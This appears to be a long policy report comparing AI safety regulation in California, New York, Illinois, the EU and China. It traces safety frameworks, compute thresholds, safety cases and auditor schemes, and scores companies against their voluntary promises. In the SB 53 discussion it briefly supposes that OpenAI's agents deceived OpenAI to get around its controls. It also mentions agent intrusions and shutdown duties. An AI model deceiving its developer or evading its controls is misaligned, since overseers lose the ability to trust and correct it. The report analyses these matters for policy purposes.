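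China then issued labelling rules, whose final version Stanford HAI dates to March 2025. Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden data in the file. China has also extended its rules to services that imitate a human personality. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of December 2025 called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for a person to take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide. The draft went further than the two American laws on AI companions, neither of which requires human intervention.

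Regulation explains much of what looks like company policy at Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers in its AI Safety Index, attributes some Chinese firms' ratings mostly to regulation.

Zhang and colleagues judge that China's existing rules primarily target harmful content and security problems, rather than catastrophic risk. (They want China to require safety frameworks, so they have a reason to stress this gap.) The government's AI Safety Governance Framework mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised through a state-backed alliance to assess their models before release. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary model framework with "red lines" for biological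 threats, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Whether the work divides by type of harm

Some evidence suggests that states and courts handle present harm while developers handle catastrophic risk. The state totals are 67 deepfake laws and two frontier laws. In the essay that scored 21 governance documents, companies' own policies had the strongest coverage of frontier risks. China has binding rules on content but voluntary frameworks for catastrophic risk, which also fits this division.

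The exceptions are important, however. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to the largest developers, though they barely affect the totals. The EU regulates both kinds of harm in one Act. Its code of practice for general-purpose models covers chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and a company that declines to sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's binding duties. There is also an exception in the other direction, since the main American law on sexual deepfakes came from Congress. The inventories provide no evidence on the part of the claim about courts, because they leave out judgments and settlements.

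The summary also does not distinguish between making a safeguard binding and carrying it out. Companies do much of the work of carrying out safeguards against both kinds of harm. Platform staff take down harmful images, chatbot operators build systems to detect suicidal users, and frontier developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities. In both fields, governments set whatever penalties exist.

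These laws are more accurately distinguished by who decides what the safeguard must achieve. Congress set the 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, and the EU decided which uses to ban. Under SB 53, developers choose the danger thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Companion chatbot laws fall in between, because legislators specified the disclosures and reminders but left much of the suicide protocol to the operator.

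## Ideas traced from think tanks and nonprofits to companies and laws

Under SB 53, developers choose their own danger thresholds, but the idea of building a company policy around such thresholds came from a small nonprofit. Dated documents show how that idea and three others moved from first proposals towards law, with most losing some of their original content along the way.

### Safety frameworks

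METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was called ARC Evals when it worked with Anthropic on the first safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) claims the concept for METR and dates the first policy to September 2023, the month Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's announcement also credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. This is close to conclusive evidence of METR's influence because it comes from the company itself rather than from METR.

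The mechanism ties protections to capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The protections include restrictions on what users can get the model to do and security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

METR first compared these policies in August 2024, when it covered three, all of which set capability thresholds and conditions for halting work. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve described protections for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory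 outputs, which are not the subjects METR had in mind. METR's counts are generous because it accepted a statement of intention for some elements.

The framework entered law in 2025, through the EU's code of practice in July and SB 53 in September. The code is stricter about thresholds than SB 53, because companies that follow it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Zhang and colleagues have since proposed that China require frameworks too, by which time Anthropic had weakened its own.

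### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation in a training run to decide which developers must write a safety framework. A developer can estimate that amount before the model exists, when nobody can yet measure how dangerous the model is.

Researchers argued for special rules on frontier models before any government had them. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, is one early example, and Ball cites it as part of the case for concentrating on the frontier. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write it, so it was not purely a think-tank product. That October, President Biden's order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order gives no source for that number, so it is unclear who chose it, even though researchers had the general idea first.

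Legislators then kept the figure but changed the conditions around it. California's vetoed SB 1047 added a minimum training cost of $100 million and a lower tier for models retrained from a larger one. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a lower tier for distilled models, which learn by imitating a bigger model. CSIS thinks that tier was a reaction to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The final versions of SB 53 and RAISE have no lower tier, but add the $500 million revenue test.

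That revenue test has more than one possible source. Ball argued in April 2025 that governments should regulate companies rather than models, because developers update models almost weekly and because thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered them. Around the time legislators were debating these bills, Anthropic published a proposal for them that also applied only to the largest developers. Legislators may simply have wanted to spare start-ups.

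The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, applying its heaviest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with 10^25 operations. Basic documentation duties start at 10^23, and the European AI Office can designate a smaller model as risky. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the state laws would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. But Anthropic also wrote a document to comply with SB 53, so the estimates probably miss some models whose developers don't publish how much computation they used.

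Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his veto message on SB 1047 that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The law he signed a year later has the same weakness. An earlier draft of it would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous and to propose a way of dealing with them, but legislators removed that requirement.

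### Safety cases

A safety framework sets out what a developer will do if a test finds danger. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a reviewer decides whether the argument holds. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

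Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted safety cases to advanced AI in March 2024. They described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite being capable, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, also published work on safety cases later that year. Google DeepMind added safety cases to its framework in 2025, for models that reach certain danger thresholds, and OpenAI made a proposal in September 2026.

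Of the four ideas, safety cases have been adopted the least in law. They are not among the measures CSIS found in every text it compared. They also depend on test results that companies do not always promise to produce. An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability works only if testers brought out everything the model could do, and METR found that only seven of the twelve company policies commit to trying.

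### Independent verification bodies

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, set out the model behind these bodies in a 2017 book. She and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), using the example of attacks that fool the AI in commercial drones. They revised the proposal several times, first in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their scheme, the government sets a target outcome, such as a low accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which, so the regulators have a reason to invent better methods.

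The journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), gives two reasons for this arrangement. Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules. Industry bodies have that knowledge but are not accountable to voters, and many of the choices are about values.

California's SB 813 began as a close relative. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow. Ball's paper on private governance cannot have been the origin, because the bill's text dates from March 2025 and the paper from April. His acknowledgements thank both Clark and Fathom's staff, so the bill and the paper more likely grew out of the same conversations. The bill changed a great deal before it became law:

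| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the terms for verifiers | What a developer would gain from verification |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general, who could not alter a verifier's plan | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The attorney general, with new rules on conflicts of interest | A presumption that it took due care, which evidence could overturn |
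| June 2026 | A new seven-member state commission | A finding that its system exceeded the legal minimum |
| Signed September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit that a court can take into account |

Most of the early objections concerned the legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes a company that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The committee also expected verifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as verifiers. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its consumer attorneys, who seldom agree, both opposed the bill.

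The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much more modest. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations, covering their expertise, independence and conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending them. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

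A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of auditors by January 2029, and from then on unregistered people may not sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way.

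Hadfield and Clark's scheme required companies to buy oversight, while the first version of SB 813 offered them a reward for doing so. The signed law does neither, so California will have rules for auditors but no general requirement that developers use them. Demand for audits may come from elsewhere, since Illinois will require them from 2028. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's scheme because it would require large developers to retain a licensed verifier.

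Independence will also be hard to secure. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press article, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. An investigator that depends on its subject for a model and computing credits is in a weak position, though none of this shows that METR went easy on OpenAI.

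### People and money

CSIS cites people who worked on several of these texts, including Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was vice-chair of the EU code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto. Clark brought the idea of regulatory markets with him from OpenAI to Anthropic.

The Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, by Ziosi and twelve others, discloses where some of its contributors went next. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's panel, moved to Anthropic. Michael Chen, who appears to be the same Michael Chen who co-wrote the proposal for safety frameworks in China, moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI incidents under SB 53. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Ball, who advised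 on the report, is now at OpenAI.

The contributors worked on the report before they changed jobs, so their moves are not evidence that their new employers shaped it. However, endorsements from a think tank, a state panel and a developer may largely reflect the views of people who have worked together for years, so counting them as three independent opinions could overstate the support.

Official credit can also be misleading. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney says SB 813 puts into law a main recommendation of the governor's panel. His statement does not mention Fathom. The panel's final report came out in June 2025, two months after the bill's first committee hearing, so it explains the bill's later shape better than its origin.

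### Licensing, which nobody in the West adopted

A licensing law would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues listed licensing as an option in their 2023 paper, and OpenAI advocated it the same year. By late 2026, neither the EU nor any American state required such a licence. China's pre-release assessment is the closest equivalent, but it mainly covers content.

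Licensing returned to the discussion in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered making companies prove new models safe before release, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for government testing. In an essay that month, Amodei called for a regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block any model that failed its tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), quotes the essay at length.

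California adopted a registration scheme for AI auditors. After January 2029, auditors will need the state's permission to check whether a frontier developer complies with state law. Developers will still be able to release models without a licence.

### Would companies have done this anyway?

Developers had their own reasons to test for dangerous capabilities, and some would surely have written down a procedure for it without METR. OpenAI published its framework within three months of Anthropic's, which suggests that it was already working on one. So METR probably shaped the form of the first few policies and brought them out some months earlier, rather than introducing the practice of testing.

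The argument is weaker for the later policies. Nine of the twelve companies joined METR's list after governments obtained promises at Seoul in May 2024. Companies willing to write a framework unprompted could have done so earlier, which suggests that government pressure mattered. The timing is not proof, because some companies may have been waiting until their models were capable enough to need a framework.

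The objection mostly fails for independent verification. Companies hire outside testers, but industry groups fought proposals to make outside checks compulsory. The Assembly committee's analysis lists four California bills, including SB 53 and the companion chatbot law, that at one stage required third-party audits but later lost the requirement. In a letter about AB 1405, trade associations said the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. Their concern was reasonable, and the new laws partly address it. The lack of qualified auditors will be a less convincing reason if the same associations oppose compulsory audits after 2029, when California has a registry and criteria.

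### Did only convenient ideas get through?

Safety frameworks let companies set their own thresholds. None of the later state bills CSIS compared included SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Illinois did make audits compulsory, but with the public support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two cases don't fit this pattern. Legislators removed the liability shield from the first version of SB 813, although it would have been very convenient for developers. The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluation of models, although the industry objected that this went beyond the AI Act. But the code exempts models similar to ones already considered safe, and developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

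Industry's convenience seems to have influenced what laws required more than which subjects they covered. Legislators repeatedly took up outside verification although industry disliked it, but they usually removed the part that would have obliged developers to act. A nonprofit that judges its influence by how many of its ideas appear in law will therefore tend to overstate it. METR can fairly claim that state law now requires something it invented, but California did not make the early policies' conditions for halting work legally binding.

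## Frontier AI laws compared with company practice

California's SB 53, which the legislature passed in September 2025, acknowledges that the major developers already wrote and published safety frameworks. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls this an industry best practice but finds some developers' reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. Legislators made the existing frameworks enforceable and added duties that companies' voluntary commitments did not generally include, such as reporting incidents to the state. An earlier California bill would have added far more requirements.

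### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including copies and modified versions. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and imposed duties on auditors. The bill set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and extended whistleblower protection to contractors and subcontractors.

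These duties were unusual by international standards. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. EU legislators never considered a shutdown duty, or duties for computing providers, when they negotiated the AI Act. Bengio supported SB 1047, and much of the technology industry opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

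In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest models, but Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the industry's objections. Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same limit, so the bill's scope was probably not the deciding reason for the veto.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and evaluation by outside experts but took no position on any bill. An official analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations.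 Wiener had introduced the bill in January 2025, five months before the final report, so the report could have influenced some of the bill's contents but not the decision to introduce it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds a wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the three state laws and the EU's code of practice. The New York column follows National Law Review, and most of the Illinois and EU details come from CSIS.

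| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers and their auditors | Companies that sign, for models above 10^25 operations or designated by the European AI Office |
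| **Published framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in summary if necessary |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks | None in the Act | Yes | Mainly through a separate EU directive |
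| **Independent audit** | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Optional, with disclosure | Compulsory every year | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Auditors can face penalties too | None in the code; fines under the AI Act |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits from 2028 | Published July 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

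Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and Tam give January 2026 as the start date for SB 53, and Wiener was discussing the law's first month in operation that February. CSIS gives January 2027, which appears to be a mistake. The January 2027 dates in the statute are deadlines for state agencies to produce reports and recommendations.

### What legislators added

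SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but sets no standards for what the framework must achieve. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including models it has not released. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

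A large developer must give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and update them monthly on its investigation. If an employee shows in court that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or handling the risk of critical incidents, and exclude contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

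The duty to report incidents is weaker than one would expect from the deadlines. Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, and most of the remaining categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. On a literal reading, the damage from the intrusion into Hugging Face would probably not make it a critical safety incident. The intrusion could still qualify if OpenAI's agents deceived OpenAI itself to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so.

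In one respect, the American laws require less than companies had already promised. The developers that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 pledged to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. An early version of RAISE would have required this by law, but legislators removed the provision, and SB 53 has no such rule. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos voluntarily in April 2026, and CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it to.

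New York followed California closely. MultiState (2025) notes that New York's governor has an unusual power to ask for amendments to a bill, and the version Kathy Hochul signed adopted California's $500 million revenue test. CSIS suggests that SB 53 became a benchmark and led other bills to resemble it. New York still kept a shorter reporting deadline and a higher penalty for repeated violations, but dropped the whistleblower protections in its original bill.

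### The audit clause

Legislators in several states have tried to make outside audits compulsory. SB 1047 contained a section on them, as Broadband Breakfast notes, and a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would require the use of outside evaluators. The first version of RAISE also required audits, but the bill met fierce opposition, and the requirement was removed before the governor signed it.

SB 53 initially had no audit requirement. In July 2025, a month after the California Report recommended outside evaluation, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a version that required annual audits from 2030. By September, legislators had removed the clause in response to opponents' concerns, according to the committee's second analysis. In other changes favourable to developers at the time, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised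 the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy groups, sponsored SB 53. Labour organisations, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The committee warned that some of these positions might predate the final amendments. Disagreement continued after the concessions. The Senate had passed an earlier version, which did not yet contain the audit clause, by 37 votes to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8.

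Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. The auditor must write a report that identifies any failure to comply, and may face penalties for neglecting its duties. CSIS worries that these penalties could discourage independent researchers from doing audits.

California may return to compulsory audits. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that they could come back under the next governor. That September, days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom ordered state agencies to meet some of the laws' deadlines about a year early, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to place evaluators inside frontier companies and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Mondaq adds that the order envisages a government-verified "kill switch", which seems similar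 to the shutdown duty in the bill Newsom vetoed.

The independence of a compulsory audit also depends on the auditor. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53, warns that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest.

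### Whether only modest bills pass

CSIS compared six state bills and observed that only the modest ones became law. This fits the record, but the sample is small. Three of the bills became law, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending in June 2026. The evidence for the conclusion is therefore one veto and the clauses that legislators removed from RAISE and SB 53.

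Illinois's SB 315 is a partial exception because it requires annual audits, which were not industry practice. Trade associations were telling California's legislators that an AI auditing profession barely existed. SB 315 also shows that not all later bills settled at the level of SB 53. It is still modest compared with SB 1047, since it has no shutdown duty and places no duties on computing providers.

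Public support from OpenAI and Anthropic probably made SB 315 easier to pass. Both companies may have thought audits were worthwhile, or they may have preferred Illinois's bill to a stricter one. Inaction had also become harder to defend, because by the time Illinois approved the bill, Mythos had led even the Trump administration to consider government review of models before release. A more accurate version of CSIS's finding would be that a state could go beyond existing practice when the largest developers were willing to accept it.

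### What changed at the companies

SB 53 had a poor result at Anthropic, even though the company had endorsed the bill. To comply, Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding protections to them, as Gallagher reports. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which it could weaken without changing its legal obligations.

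A law that penalises a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to put less in the framework. This weakens the main argument for these laws. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Audits would not remove the incentive to write a weaker framework. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit of its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

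SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic's voluntary policy in a limited way. It bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, including statements that aren't about the compliance framework. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following the voluntary policy, the attorney general could argue that it had broken the law. The ban would not prevent Anthropic from openly weakening the policy, as it did in February 2026.

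The same month, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity, became an early test of the duty to follow a published framework. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. No independent body settles such disputes before release, and only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53.

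Outsiders also cannot count the incident reports that companies have filed in California, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The exemption also covers whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised summary of incidents each year. Until the first summary appears, the lack of published reports is not evidence that companies filed none.

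LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI has not said whether it told the European AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal that June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about which incidents companies must report may partly explain this. So the EU's longer list of harms does not guarantee that its regulators hear about more of them.

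### New York's enforcement bodies

New York has prepared for RAISE by assigning its ongoing administration to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT has opened an online portal where large developers operating in New York must register by 1 January 2027. They must renew their disclosure statements at least every two years, and current guidance requires them to file summaries of internal risk assessments within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

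After a hearing, a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement or files false information can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The attorney general, whose AI unit dates from 17 November 2026, handles the larger penalties in the table. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Act, but they may have claims under other laws.

These arrangements give New York a list of the companies it must supervise, which SB 53 does not require California to compile. The regular deadlines should also make a missing document easier to notice than an incident that a company does not report. The arrangements do not yet provide evidence of how developers behave.

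### Codification or influence

Similarities between a law and company policies do not show whether the law codified existing practice or companies wrote their policies because they expected the law. Anthropic published one of the first safety frameworks five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so California's later requirement codified the practice of the earliest companies. Either explanation is possible for a developer that published its first framework in 2025, while several states were debating bills.

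Anthropic's legislative proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, is harder to interpret because Anthropic intended it to inform the debates on the state bills. Where the proposal matches the final laws, Anthropic may have persuaded legislators, or it may have proposed what it already expected them to pass.

A company's written policies can also resemble the law more closely than its conduct does. CSIS cites an Oxford study from 2025 that found company frameworks closely aligned with the EU's code. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. A law copied from the industry's documents could therefore still have required more than some companies were doing.

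The removed clauses are easier to explain because the committee recorded why legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, though its analysis does not identify which opponent's objections mattered most. The best evidence of effects on conduct would come from duties that were new to companies. If a developer first set up an anonymous reporting channel or began writing quarterly summaries of internal risks in early 2026, SB 53 would be the most likely cause.

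## Audits of voluntary promises

Companies had been making safety promises to governments for more than two years before SB 53 took effect. Researchers and watchdogs have since checked many of these promises, mostly by reading what the companies published, so their audits are good evidence of what companies wrote but weaker evidence of what they did.

### The promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Apple signed in July 2024, when officials, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The companies promised to:

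- have staff and outsiders test models for dangers;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights against theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
- publish their models' capabilities, limits and safety evaluations;
- research societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
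- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The document was three pages long and often vague. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a weaker model without breaking its promises. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The promises were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they remained in place after President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order.

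Britain began a series of international summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained more specific promises from 16 developers, later joined by four others. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

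By then governments had lost much of their interest in safety. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, and that Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". India named the next summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Companies had also let an accord on protecting elections from AI expire at the end of 2024, although many had published progress reports on it.

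The White House Accord of September 2026 is another set of safety promises, one page long. Besides the audits and board committees, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists controls during both training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking other systems.

### The audit of the White House commitments

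*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 16 signatories against 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, gathered up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the full team of four settled the rest.

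The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with a mean of 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper also gives the mean as 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores it describes average 17%. Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with a mean of 34%.

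Some of the high scores are too generous. The mean for identifying AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on risk because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps without deducting points for contradictory ones, so Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

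All these scores measure disclosure. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it, and score zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but Wang and colleagues argue that at least one company met each indicator on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. They also point out that several signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect weights doesn't suit them well.

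The audit also lacks a baseline, because nobody scored the same companies in June 2023, and it did not include similar companies that never signed. OpenAI could therefore have scored 83% even if the commitments changed nothing there. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They want companies to report on each promise six months after making it, partly to clarify what the companies would have done anyway.

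### Who kept the Seoul promise

It is easier to check whether a company published a framework than whether it protected its weights. Of the 20 signatories, only the 12 companies on METR's list had published a framework by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list.

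According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), more than half of the twelve date from 2025, the year of the deadline. xAI published a draft that February, but Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months late.

Signatories of the Seoul promise agreed to do more than publish a document. In METR's comparison, only six companies had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore put the central parts of the promise in writing.

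Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Low scores were to be expected, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its safety procedures, but a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often relied on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". Seven scored zero on internal audit. None had a proper process for discovering kinds of danger it was not already looking for.

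These grades apply only to the text, so a careful company would do badly if its document was short, and a company with a detailed document would do well even if it ignored it. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for the version of its policy that still contained the commitment to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

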